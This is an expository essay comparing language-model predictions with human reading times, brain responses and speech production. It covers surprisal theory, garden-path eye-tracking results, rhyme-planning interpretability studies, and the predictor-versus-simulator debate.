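The newspaper reports of the Rovers match show how a model can predict text better than people do and still differ from their guesses. A model that matches the newspapers gives *one* a probability of 0.85 and *two* a probability of 0.15, and its loss on the score is 0.61 bits. The guesses of people who had not followed the match were 0.35 for *nil*, 0.45 for *one* and 0.20 for *two*, which would give a loss of 1.33 bits if used as predictions. The total variation distance between the model's probabilities and people's guesses is 0.40. Training the model to match people's guesses exactly would reduce this distance to zero but more than double the loss.

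The two findings are compatible, and the first helps produce the second. When a model predicts text better than readers because it knows more than they do, further improvement moves its guesses away from theirs. But improvement that corrects a model's mistakes can bring its guesses closer to both the text and people's guesses, as seems to have happened within the Pythia family. We therefore can't infer much about how well a model stands in for a group of readers from its superhuman prediction, or about how well it fits text from a moderate cloze correlation.

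Four-word openings like Smith and Levy's would help separate the two sources of disagreement, since researchers can count which words writers used next, ask people to guess the next word, and record a model's probabilities for the same openings. A model that gave *role* about 94% after *He played a key* would differ from the students because it matched the writers, while one that gave it 20% would match neither group.

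## Comparing a model with readers' eyes and brains

People who guess a missing word have time to consider several candidates, while people reading normally do not. Readers look longer at some words than at others, and their brains respond more strongly to some words. Researchers compare these signals with each word's surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability in context. If the probability comes from a language model, the surprisal is the model's loss on that word.

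### Why an unexpected word should take longer

According to surprisal theory, words with higher surprisal are harder to process. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, trace the idea to two papers. In 2001, John Hale took probabilities from a parser, a program that works out the possible grammatical structures of an unfinished sentence, and proposed that less probable continuations take longer to read. In 2008, Roger Levy developed this into an account of how readers divide their resources among the possible structures.

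On this account, a reader spreads belief over all the sentences that might be under way, and each new word rules some of them out. The effort is the size of the revision, measured by the KL divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones. Let $P(T)$ be the reader's probability for a complete sentence $T$ before the word $w$ arrives. Sentences that do not have $w$ in this place drop to zero. All the others become more probable by the same factor, $1/p(w)$, so that the total is one again. Therefore

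$$\sum_T P(T\mid w)\,\log_2\frac{P(T\mid w)}{P(T)}=\log_2\frac{1}{p(w)}=-\log_2 p(w),$$

and the size of the revision is the surprisal.

Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, give the example *The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion*. Readers tend to take *the dog* as what the hiker found, until *was* forces them to treat it as the subject of a new clause. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence. Suppose a reader gave *was* a probability of 5%, which is a surprisal of 4.3 bits. With the opening *The hiker found that the dog*, the probability might have been 40% and the surprisal 1.3 bits. If surprisal theory is right, this three-bit difference explains the whole difference in difficulty between the two versions.

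### What surprisal adds to length and frequency

Long words and rare words take longer to read in any context, and they also tend to be harder to predict. A simple correlation between surprisal and reading time would therefore prove little. Researchers instead fit a regression such as

$$\text{time}=b_0+b_1\,\text{length}+b_2\,\text{frequency}+b_3\,\text{position}+b_4\,\text{surprisal},$$

usually with an adjustment for fast and slow readers. They fit it with and without the last term and compare how well the two versions predict reading times. If $b_4$ is 4 milliseconds per bit, the three bits in the hiker example predict a delay of 12 milliseconds. Since the eyes rest on a point for about 200 to 250 milliseconds on average, according to *EMTeC*, a collection of eye movements on machine-written texts, such effects are small and it takes many readers to measure them.

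Nair and Oh used this method to compare GPT-2's surprisal with surprisal calculated from cloze responses. They used six measures of reading time, four from eye tracking and two from self-paced reading, in which people press a button to see the next word. On all four eye-tracking measures, adding GPT-2's surprisal to a regression that already contained cloze surprisal improved the prediction, but adding cloze surprisal to one that already contained GPT-2's did not. Neither predicted the self-paced reading times very well.

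To find out why GPT-2 did better, Nair and Oh removed possible advantages from its probabilities one at a time. They started with its finer resolution. Under their smoothing rule, a word that none of 40 people gave gets a probability of 1/240, or 7.9 bits, whether it is unusual or absurd. So they sampled only as many words from GPT-2 as there were human answers and calculated its probabilities from those samples. They also grouped words with similar vectors and gave each word its group's total probability, so that *couch* and *sofa* could count as equally expected. Finally, they removed GPT-2's ability to distinguish between rare words. Each change made the predictions of reading times significantly worse, and with the resolution matched, GPT-2 no longer beat the cloze responses.

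The first of these advantages comes mostly from how psychologists measure people's expectations. With many more answers per sentence, cloze surprisal might predict reading times as well as GPT-2 does. The other two show that reading times vary with GPT-2's fine distinctions, but whether readers' own expectations are that fine remains to be tested. Rare words are also hard to recognise, and a single frequency term may not account for all the difficulty. Nair and Oh say that model probabilities might fit the data for reasons unrelated to human prediction.

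Taking word probabilities from a language model instead of cloze responses can reverse a conclusion. In 2021, Brothers and Kuperberg used cloze responses and found that reading times depend on the probability itself, not on its logarithm. If so, a fall in probability from 50% to 25% slows a reader 25 times as much as a fall from 2% to 1%, whereas surprisal theory predicts that both slow the reader equally. When other researchers substituted GPT-2's probabilities, the same reading times supported a logarithmic relationship.

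### Why larger models fit reading times worse

In 2018, Goodkind and Bicknell reported that the better a language model predicted text, the better it predicted reading times. In 2023, Oh and Schuler reported the opposite for larger transformers. Many psycholinguists have since settled on the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019, because its surprisal values fit their data best.

One explanation is the superhuman memory that Oh and Linzen describe. When a text states a fact that a large model has stored but many readers never knew, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace, the model gives the word low surprisal, but the word probably still slows those readers down. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Reading Time Best*, propose instead that reading time depends on simple statistics of short word sequences (n-grams), while the best transformers learn more complex ones.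 Among the neural models they compared, those with predictions closest to n-gram probabilities also best matched eye movements. This does not prove that readers rely on such statistics, since models close to n-grams probably also lack the detailed knowledge that ordinary readers lack, and both explanations could be right.

Michaelov and Levy's proposal fits Jacobs and Grobol's finding that larger Pythia models followed word-sequence counts less closely but agreed better with people's cloze answers. Making a model larger can therefore make it more like people deliberately completing a sentence and less like people reading one. If so, no single scale can measure how humanlike a model is.

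### Reading forwards and going back

Readers of difficult sentences slow down and go back to reread. Timkey and colleagues recorded both behaviours with an eye tracker to find out how much of the difficulty surprisal explains. They paired each difficult sentence with an easier one. For example, *Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation* misleads readers until they reach the critical word, *deserves*. The easier version has a comma after *changed*, which prevents the misunderstanding. The researchers analysed data from 368 of the 424 participants, leaving out those who answered too many comprehension questions wrongly or blinked too often at the critical words.

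The participants also read 40 ordinary sentences from the Provo Corpus. Timkey and colleagues calculated 409 sets of surprisal values, using models that differed in design, size and amount of training. For each set, they fitted the regression to the ordinary sentences only, then used it to predict how people would read the difficult ones. If surprisal explains all of the difficulty, each bit of surprisal should add the same amount of difficulty in both kinds of sentence.

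The table shows how much the ambiguity added to reading time, averaged over three kinds of garden-path sentence. Forward reading time covers cases in which the reader's eyes left the word to the right. Go-past time covers cases in which they went back to earlier text, and includes all rereading until they moved past the word.

| Effect of the ambiguity | People, critical word | Best model | People, next word | Best model |
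|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| How often the eyes went back | +92% | +8% | +102% | +21% |
| Go-past time | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

As far as the data show, surprisal predicts forward reading well. But the measured effect of 17 milliseconds could plausibly be anything from 6 to 27, so the agreement is partly due to imprecise measurement, and for one kind of sentence the effect on the next word was three times GPT-2's prediction. The failure on rereading is far too large for this imprecision to explain. The predictions are too low even before readers look back. Just before they did so, they spent 51 milliseconds longer on the word because of the ambiguity, while the best model predicted 6.

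Larger surprisal values would not easily fix this. Timkey and colleagues assumed that each bit of surprisal adds a generous 12.4 milliseconds to go-past time. At that rate, the ambiguity would have to add about 34 bits to reach even the low end of the human effect on the next word, making the critical word about 17 billion times less probable. The model with this coefficient gave no word in the experiment a surprisal above 25 bits.

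No rule that converts surprisal alone into reading time can fit both ordinary and garden-path sentences, even if the time per bit rises steeply for very surprising words. The researchers tested this by comparing words with the same surprisal in both kinds of sentence. After words with a GPT-2 surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, the average go-past time was 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences.

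Making the models more like human readers, by giving some explicit grammatical structures and having others forget part of the context at random, did not help either. Models with more parameters and more training data predicted even smaller garden-path effects, which extends Oh and Schuler's finding to difficult sentences.

The researchers think that readers go back when they can't fit a word into the structure they have built, and that rereading is part of how they correct that structure. A transformer has no close counterpart. Because no position uses information from later ones, the vectors at *changed* and *file* do not change when the model reads *deserves*. The model does the same amount of computation for that word as for any other, and any correction has to happen at that position or later.

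The forward result calls for caution because readers' own behavior determines which cases count as forward reading. These may include many cases in which the reader never settled on the wrong structure or did not notice a problem. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* reports a similar pattern for ungrammatical verbs. Surprisal may fit forward reading partly because the worst misunderstandings are missing from those cases. *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms* tries to separate these possibilities. Its statistical model estimates how often a sentence misleads readers, how much difficulty this causes and how much effort the repair takes, while allowing for readers who were not paying attention.

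### Responses in the brain

Brain recordings can show a response to a word even when the eyes do not move. In an example from *The neurobiology of human sequential signal prediction*, the last word of *He spread the warm bread with socks* produces a large N400, a negative voltage that peaks after about 400 milliseconds. Grammatical violations tend to produce a P600, a positive voltage after about 600 milliseconds. Timkey and colleagues cite an experiment that recorded brain activity and eye movements together. When the last word of a sentence made no sense, it produced an N400 whether or not readers looked back, but a large P600 only when they did. This gives some support to the idea that rereading involves a separate process.

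A model's surprisal predicts the size of the N400 fairly well, but not always. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* cites work in which surprisal predicted too large a response in some cases and too small a response in others, such as violations of how events normally unfold.

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein and colleagues asked whether the brain, like a language model, predicts a word before it arrives. They used recordings from electrodes inside the skull and two quantities from GPT-2. The entropy of the model's predictions measures its uncertainty before a word, while surprisal depends on which word comes. In the cat example, the entropy is 1.30 bits whichever word follows, but the surprisal is 0.7 bits for *mat* and 3.3 for *moon*. Brain activity increased about 400 milliseconds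 after the start of a surprising word, and the researchers linked this response to GPT-2's confidence before the word.

Brain activity before a word is harder to interpret than activity after it. Suppose someone hears *a cup of* and the brain is still responding to *cup*. Because *cup* and *tea* often occur together, a statistical analysis could use that activity to predict that the name of a drink is coming, even if the listener's brain had predicted nothing. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, reanalysed earlier recordings and argue that activity before a word does not show that the brain has activated the word in advance. The journal's editors call the study valuable but its evidence incomplete. Garg raised a similar problem about probes, whose scores may come largely from the input.

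Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues (2026), in *The predictive brain*, recorded electrical and magnetic brain signals from 29 people listening to an audiobook. According to the La Nueva España newspaper article *El cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial predicen el lenguaje*, the book was a German science-fiction story of about 50 minutes, and the analysis concerned its nouns. Nouns produced a smaller N400 when the models gave them a high probability. Two Llama models, which read from left to right, matched the recordings better than BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a gap. BERT differs from Llama in other ways too, so reading direction may not explain the difference. The Llama with one billion parameters did better than the one with three billion, which agrees with the reading studies but is weak evidence about size because only two sizes were compared.

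The newspaper's headline claims that brains and language models predict language in the same way. The newspaper reports a correlation between the model's probabilities and brain signals, with a p-value below 0.001. A p-value that low makes it hard to believe that the two are unrelated, but it doesn't show that the relation is strong, let alone that brains and models work alike.

In *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, Zou, Ding, Poeppel and colleagues measured the brain's response to the surprisal of morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, such as *walk* and *-ed*. In three experiments with magnetic recordings, the response was stronger when a morpheme continued a grammatical phrase than when it began a new one, and it also depended on how certain the boundary was. Recordings from electrodes in people listening to English stories confirmed the pattern. In the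 regression above, $b_4$ would therefore have to be larger inside a phrase than at its start. A language model may well give different probabilities in the two positions, but its training loss weights each bit of surprisal equally in both.

ESI (2026), the institute where some of the researchers work, explains this as a compromise between accurate prediction and limited working memory. The institute also claims in its announcement that the brain is not a next-word-prediction machine, which goes further than the experiments support. They found that the brain responds to surprisal and that grammatical structure changes the response. These results are compatible with Goldstein and colleagues' finding that surprising words produce more activity, but they count against the idea that a single process of word-by-word prediction, the same at every position, accounts for the recordings.

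A listener also has to work out who did what to whom. In *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures*, Huber, Sauppe and colleagues (2024) studied this using brain responses to words. They could predict the responses from surprisal only when they added an agent preference, a tendency to assume that a participant in an event is the one doing something. This suggests that people use expectations about events that a model's word probabilities do not fully capture.

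### From a correlation to a shared mechanism

The correlation is not in doubt, and *What's Surprising About Surprisal* counts surprisal among the robust predictors of both behaviour and brain activity. What it implies about mechanisms depends on a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew in 1982. A theory at his computational level specifies what a system computes and why, one at the algorithmic level specifies the representations and the steps, and one at the implementational level specifies the physical parts that carry out the steps.

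For example, one person might add 27 and 15 by columns, carrying a one, while another adds 10 to 27 and then 5. They compute the same function with different algorithms, and either method can be done on paper or in the head. Their answers don't show who used which method, but their response times might, if sums with a carry slow only the first person down. Reading times and brain signals could likewise reveal something about people's methods that cloze answers cannot.

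A good fit between surprisal and data from readers does not show whether readers build grammatical trees, vectors or something else. In Levy's derivation, the reader spreads belief over possible structures, but these structures cancel out, leaving only the probability of the word. Some researchers welcome this because it lets them test the theory without deciding which structures readers build.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing three models of about the same size, GPT-2, Pythia and the BERT-like RoBERTa. GPT-2 and Pythia gave people's cloze answers very similar final probabilities, with a correlation of 0.92. The researchers then applied each model's output step to its earlier layers to see what it would have predicted there. In Pythia, the probabilities of people's answers rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa they changed sharply at the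 last layer. Given an unfinished sentence about Easter Island's damaged ecosystem, an early layer of Pythia produced strings of brackets, while GPT-2's first layer already produced common words such as *the* and *an*.

Part of this contrast may come from the method. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to turn words into vectors and vectors into words. Pythia uses two separate matrices, so its early vectors may hold information about words that cannot be decoded with the output matrix. Still, GPT-2's fit to human data is weak evidence that people work like GPT-2, because a model that reaches its probabilities differently would fit almost equally well.

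A model can fit reading times well even when the data contain a basic error. In May 2025, the maintainers of the Natural Stories Corpus announced that its self-paced reading times had been off by one word. More than 120 papers cite the corpus, and many had reported that surprisal predicted its reading times well. The good fit may have a harmless explanation, since difficulty with one word often delays readers on the next. But as Buxó-Lugo and colleagues say, researchers who thought they were explaining the effort on one word were explaining the effort on its neighbour, and the good fit did not reveal the mistake.

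Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also criticise researchers, including Timkey and colleagues, for running hundreds of models as if they were interchangeable. This objection seems stronger against successes than against failures. If many different models predict forward reading, their success does not favour any one mechanism. But when 409 sets of surprisal values all fail to predict rereading, the peculiarities of a single model are an unlikely cause. Researchers also learn more from failures when the models include explicit hypotheses. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object to Oh and Linzen's proposal to limit models' memory until they match people, because it would turn human behaviour into a benchmark. Yet specifying how a model forgets is a way to state a hypothesis about the algorithm, which is what they want from researchers. Two of the models in the eye-tracking study included such a hypothesis,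 and the data counted against it as a full explanation of rereading.

At the computational level, there is decent evidence that reading forwards involves something that varies with a word's probability. The case that readers and models share an algorithm is much weaker, and rereading is evidence against it. Neurons and computer chips differ at the implementational level, but that would not matter if the algorithms were the same.

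### Understanding language and producing it

All of these experiments measured people reading or listening. A reader has to work out what a sentence means, while its writer usually knows from the start. The writer of a garden-path sentence may never notice the ambiguity, so we can learn little from readers' 584-millisecond delay about how the sentence was written.

Probability does affect speech. *Using stochastic language models (SLM) to map lexical, syntactic, and phonological information* cites findings that speakers tend to take less time to say words with lower surprisal. A speaker might shorten a predictable word because it comes to mind easily, or because the listener needs less help to recognise it. Neither explanation requires the speaker to have chosen the word by weighing the probabilities of all possible next words, as a language model does, and neither describes how speakers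 plan ahead.

The cloze procedure is closer to writing because people have to produce a word, but they have no message of their own to express and no time limit. Even so, the models that best match cloze answers differ from those that best match reading times. Testing whether a model produces language as people do therefore requires evidence from people who are speaking or writing.

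## Comparing how people and transformers produce a word

A speaker usually has something to say before choosing the words, while a language model calculates what might come next from only the words so far. Long before transformers existed, psychologists learned much of what they know about speaking by collecting slips of the tongue and timing people as they described pictures.

### From a message to a sound

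The best-known account of speaking comes from the Dutch psychologist Willem Levelt, who presented it in his 1989 book *Speaking* and developed it with Ardi Roelofs and Antje Meyer in 1999. Suppose a guest wants more tea. In Levelt's model, the guest first forms a message, which is the content of the request without any words. For each part of the message, the guest then selects a lemma, which is a word with its grammar but not yet its sound. The lemma for *tea*, for example, is a noun that goes with *some* and not with *many*. Once the words are in order, the guest retrieves their sounds, divides them into syllables and prepares the movements of the tongue and lips. The guest also checks the result before and after saying it, using the same system that people use to understand others. People take about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture but say two or three words a second in conversation,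 so they must work on several words at once, each at a different stage.

Slips of the tongue are the main evidence for the order of these stages. People make roughly one slip per thousand words, and linguists such as Victoria Fromkin and Merrill Garrett collected many of them. Words that change places usually belong to the same grammatical category and may come from different phrases, while sounds that change places usually come from neighbouring words of any category. Garrett concluded that speakers first arrange words over a longer stretch and then fill in the sounds over a shorter one. One speaker who meant to say *an eating marathon* said *a meeting arathon*. The *m* had moved to the front of *eating* and the article had changed to match, so the speaker must have chosen *a* after the sounds moved.

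Sometimes a speaker has selected a word but can't retrieve its sound. In 1966, Roger Brown and David McNeill read students the definitions of rare words such as *sextant*. Students who felt the word was on the tip of their tongue guessed its first letter correctly more than half the time. Italian speakers in this state can often give the missing noun's grammatical gender, which fits Levelt's claim that speakers retrieve a word's grammar before its sound.

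Psychologists disagree about how separate the stages are. In Levelt's model, a word's sounds don't influence whether the speaker selects it. Gary Dell proposed in 1986 that they do, which would explain why slips that resemble the intended word in both meaning and sound, such as *rat* for *cat*, are more common than chance predicts. Levelt and his colleagues replied that these slips may be more common because speakers checking their words are less likely to notice them.

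### How far ahead people plan

In a 1996 study, Meyer had people describe pairs of pictures, such as an arrow next to a bag, while they heard a distracting word. A word related in meaning to either object delayed the start of the sentence. A word that sounded like the first noun made speakers start sooner, but one that sounded like the second had no effect. The speakers had apparently chosen both nouns before they started speaking but prepared the sound of only the first.

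How far ahead people plan also depends on the circumstances. Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets (2002), cited in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), asked people to solve sums and give the answer in a sentence such as *The answer is 43*. Without a deadline, people took longer to start the sentence when the sum was harder, even though the number came last. With a deadline, they started sooner, but harder sums also made the sentence itself take longer to say, so they were evidently still calculating as they spoke.

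Writers have more time than speakers. They tend to type in short bursts, pausing longer before a new sentence than before a new word. Linda Flower and John Hayes argued in 1981 that writers move back and forth between planning, writing and revising rather than doing them in order. Most of this is invisible in the finished text. A model trained on a published essay learns to predict the final version from left to right, even if the author wrote the ending first and deleted half of the middle.

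The ability to speak may also help people predict what others will say. Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed in 2013 that listeners silently imitate a speaker, work out what they themselves would mean by those words, and use their own speech production system to predict what comes next. In a 2018 experiment by Clara Martin and colleagues, Spanish readers' brains normally responded to an article whose gender did not fit the noun they expected. This response weakened when they had to keep producing a syllable while reading, but not when they only listened to one. However, people with severe speech impairments can still understand a great deal, and Pickering later described this kind of prediction as optional. If the theory is right, people can predict words using the system that produces their own speech. A language model also uses one system for both tasks, but that system is trained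 to predict.

### What a transformer does for one token

A transformer does the same amount of computation for every token, whether it is a comma or the answer to a hard sum. Each token that the sampling program draws becomes part of the context for the next. The program also keeps the keys and values from earlier positions, so work done at one token can help with later ones. But the text so far fully determines those keys and values, so the only new information each draw adds is the token itself.

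A model can produce the same requests as people, in the same proportions, without settling in advance what it will say. Suppose that 60% of guests want tea and 40% want coffee. Half the tea drinkers ask for *a pot of tea* and half for *a cup of tea*, while the coffee drinkers all ask for *a cup of coffee*. The three requests have shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A model that matches the guests gives *cup* a probability of 0.7. After *a cup of*, it gives *tea* about 0.43 and *coffee* about 0.57. Multiplying these by 0.7 gives 0.3 and 0.4, so the model produces all three requests in the same shares as the guests. But a guest who has said *a cup of* already knows which drink is coming, while nothing in the model has settled it. The model's probabilities average over the possible messages, just as they average over writers.

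In *Nature* in 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described what happens when a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. At the end, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A person who plays fairly chooses the object before the first question. A chatbot can do the same if it writes private notes before it answers, because the object is then part of its context.

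Speakers, like readers, soon forget exact wording that a transformer can still use. A speaker can't take a word back but can correct it, as in *turn left, I mean right*, and a writer can delete it without trace. A token that a model has produced normally stays in the context. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, discuss the popular objection that errors therefore accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. They reply that a program could check the output and go back to an earlier point, if the model has learned to predict well. Models trained to reason in writing can also correct themselves in a draft that the user may never see.

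*A meeting arathon* is an error because the speaker meant to say something else. A base model has no intended message that its output could fail to match. If people type *teh* once for every thousand times they type *the*, a perfect model of their text will produce *teh* at the same rate, which is not a mistake by the standard of the loss. We can call a model's output an error only by some other standard, such as the dictionary, the facts or the user's request.

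### Does a model choose its rhyme in advance?

A transformer could still prepare for words it has not yet produced, and rhymes are a convenient place to look for such planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could continue a couplet that begins *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*. It could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme when it reaches the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

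Researchers at Anthropic studied this couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They used a second network to break the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to go with one recognisable concept. The model's second line was *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. Features for both *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the *rabbit* features, the line became *His hunger was a powerful habit*, so the words before the rhyme changed too. They then added features for *rabbit* or *green* at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended in that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had no effect at any other token. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

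This is good evidence against pure improvisation, at least for some poems. It is not evidence that the model had settled on one word, since two candidates were active together. A speaker may also consider two rhymes at once, but normally has to choose one to say anything.

Claude's parameters are not public, so Maar and colleagues developed a simpler test and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of many first lines that rhymed with *sick*, did the same for lines that rhymed with *pain*, and used the difference to push the model from one rhyme to the other. They made this change at a single token, and most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. In one example, *Soaring above where true joy will sing* became *Soaring above bathed in a golden light*.

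To check that the middle of the line had also changed, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It produced the new rhyme about as often as it produced the original rhyme in ordinary couplets, so the model had written words that led up to the new rhyme. They conclude that such planning is universal, even in small models.

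*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives a reason to be more cautious. Ma and Rui replaced a model's activations at one position with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the line break changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time, although with only five pairs of prompts the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 78%. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the word to be rhymed to the line break. In the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, the same replacement did almost nothing, even though a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. In those models, the replacement changed the rhyme only when made at the last word of the first line.

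In most of Maar and colleagues' models too, the change worked well only at that last word. But that is the word the model has to rhyme with, and a person who misheard *wing* as *height* would also write a different second line, even if they improvised it. The changes in the middle of the line show that the rhyme affects the model's words before the end, but not that the model has already chosen a rhyming word when the line begins. In one Gemma model, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried most of the rhyme's influence in four example couplets, usually towards the end of the line.

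Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if something inside it causes both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. They gave Qwen models sentences such as *Someone who handles financial records is*. To continue with *an* instead of *a*, a model has to anticipate *accountant*. The model with 14 billion parameters correctly predicted *an* more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always predicted *a*. Features for *accountant* were active before the article, and suppressing them made *an* less likely. When models had wrongly predicted *a*, making these features five times as strong greatly improved their performance. Neither change had much effect on sentences where *a* was right, probably because the models predict *a* by default. In couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme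 ahead of time but seldom planned far ahead.

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in answers to questions. When they pushed a model from *eye* towards *heart*, it used *an* less often and *a* more often before the noun. The speaker who said *a meeting arathon* also matched the article to the word that followed, but was already preparing to say that word. A model that prints *an* has only made some nouns more likely, and it may sample *auditor* next instead of *accountant*.

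Rhymes and the choice between "a" and "an" require some preparation, but most prose gives a writer more freedom. Ma and Rui also used probes to try to predict later tokens from the activations of three large models on ordinary text. The probes did no better than guessing common words when predicting eight tokens ahead. More complex probes might do better, but so far there is little sign that models usually choose words that far in advance.

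*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* examines how such preparation arises in training. Training small models on children's stories in the same myopic way as the Othello model raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes could still read simple grammar from the activations about as well as before. Preparing for later tokens therefore helps a model write stories but does not seem necessary for simple grammar.

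A model can prepare for later words without planning them, though. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the features that revealed the most about upcoming tokens did not have the most effect on later predictions; if anything, they tended to have less. The researchers conclude that upcoming tokens can be read from activations mainly because neighbouring tokens require similar information. A football report, for instance, uses words about football throughout, so an activation that helps to predict the next word also contains information about the ones after it. This explanation may well hold for ordinary prose, but it does not account for the rhyme experiments, where changing an activation changed what the model wrote.

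### A route that training fails to teach

Training on next tokens can also prevent a model from learning to look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan show this with a simple map on which several roads lead out from a centre. Suppose the centre is 7, and one road runs from it through 12 and 3 to 41, while another runs through 25 and 8 to 60. The model receives the road segments in random order, along with the start, 7, and the destination, 41. It has to answer 7, 12, 3, 41. The easy solution is to start at 41 and follow the only road back to 7.

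During training, the model always sees the correct beginning of the answer. Once it has seen 12, it can find the next number by looking for the segment that leads on from 12, without considering the destination. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every number except the first one after the start, so predicting that number is the model's only training in the whole procedure for tracing the road back. One wrong step in the procedure usually makes the answer wrong, so a model that has most of the steps right gets no feedback that it is close.

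The models learned 200,000 training maps perfectly but failed on new maps of the same shape. With five roads, they chose the right one about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. This happened with transformers, including a pretrained one, and with a newer recurrent design called Mamba. If the models had spread their probability evenly over the five roads, their average loss would not look alarming, because the first choice would add 2.3 bits and the remaining numbers would add almost nothing.

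When Bachmann and Nagarajan asked for the answer in reverse order, even small models learned the task, so the networks could represent and learn the solution. They also trained models to produce the whole answer without seeing any of it. This was usually too hard, but the models learned to find the route on some of the easier maps. The fault here lies in combining left-to-right order with training on correct beginnings.

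The task is artificial, and a model that can write notes first could trace the road back from 41 and then copy it out in the right order. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models fail in similar ways on stories. An author may invent a character's past to make the ending work, then mention it long before the end. A model that learns to continue the story from that past might not learn why the author included it. They have not tested this, but a model could plausibly fit finished texts closely in this way without learning how writers arrive at them.

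### Predictors, imitators and simulators

A text can be much harder to predict than to write. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, uses the example of hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short string and is, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. Suppose a writer chooses a secret of 64 random bits, computes its hash, and prints the hash followed by the secret. The writer computes only one hash, but a reader who wants to predict the secret from it may have to try up to $2^{64}$ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion.

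Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, concludes that a model's training task leaves room for improvement beyond human intelligence. A model could lower its loss further by inverting hashes, or by predicting the results section of a scientific paper from the methods. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting a person's mistake requires knowing how that person thinks. He compares the predictor to an actress who accurately portrays a character's errors without being as prone to error herself.

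The hash example also applies to a model that only writes. If a base model prints such a pair from left to right, it must produce the hash before the secret. If it drew the characters of the hash at random, it would then face the same problem as the reader. The task is easy for the human writer, who can choose the secret before writing the text, and a model with private notes could do the same.

Several readers criticised the argument in comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One objected that training a system on a prediction task does not necessarily produce something best described as a predictor. Another pointed out that we can infer little about what a particular model will achieve from the lowest possible loss. The second point seems decisive for hashes. A model that can't invert them has a loss of 64 bits on each secret, but no small change to its parameters would reduce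 that loss, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow. The route-finding experiment shows that training can fail even when the solution is easy.

Yudkowsky also calls the models' task harder than being an actual human. Critics replied that people also face tasks where they can always improve, such as predicting the next signals from their own eyes. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly compares the models' task to predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by predicting sensory input. If the theory is right, both people and models learn by predicting, but that alone doesn't explain how either of them thinks. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading of his claim, that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. The token-guessing game supports that reading, since even small models beat every player.

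The writer janus had offered a different picture in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which the blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts with older speculation about AI systems that pursue a built-in goal. Janus compares a model trained on prediction to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to what happens under those laws. A character may want something without the model wanting it. Shanahan and colleagues similarly describe chatbots as playing roles. They say that in the guessing game, the chatbot keeps open a range of characters, each with a different object in mind, and every answer narrows the range.

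Researchers can test whether a model simulates writers by checking whether evidence about the writer changes what the model writes later. T5 used earlier British and American spellings imperfectly, which suggests that it tracked who was writing, but less well than an ideal simulator would.

A stronger version of the claim is that the model reproduces what goes on in a writer's mind, including the choice of a message. The guessing game counts against this, because a fair player has one object in mind from the start. The rhyme experiments give it some support, because a few models prepare an ending before they write towards it. But a model could do this because it makes the next words easier to predict, whether or not poets work that way.

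Yudkowsky ends by denying that GPTs are simulators, although his actress would be a good simulator in the weaker sense, because she produces the right lines for a character by working out what the character would say. Both pictures apply mainly to base models. One reader of his post remarked that developers now use so much synthetic text and further training that a model trained only to predict human text is now mostly of academic interest.

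### The same text, the same function or the same process

A model can match the guests in the café example in three ways. It produces the same text if it asks for tea and coffee in the same proportions as they do. It computes the same function if it also gives the right probabilities in every other context, such as a café that has run out of cups. It uses the same process only if it produces its words through the same steps. The model in the example doesn't, because it never chooses a drink before naming it.

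Low held-out loss is good evidence that a real base model computes nearly the same function as writers taken as a group, but only in contexts like those in the test.

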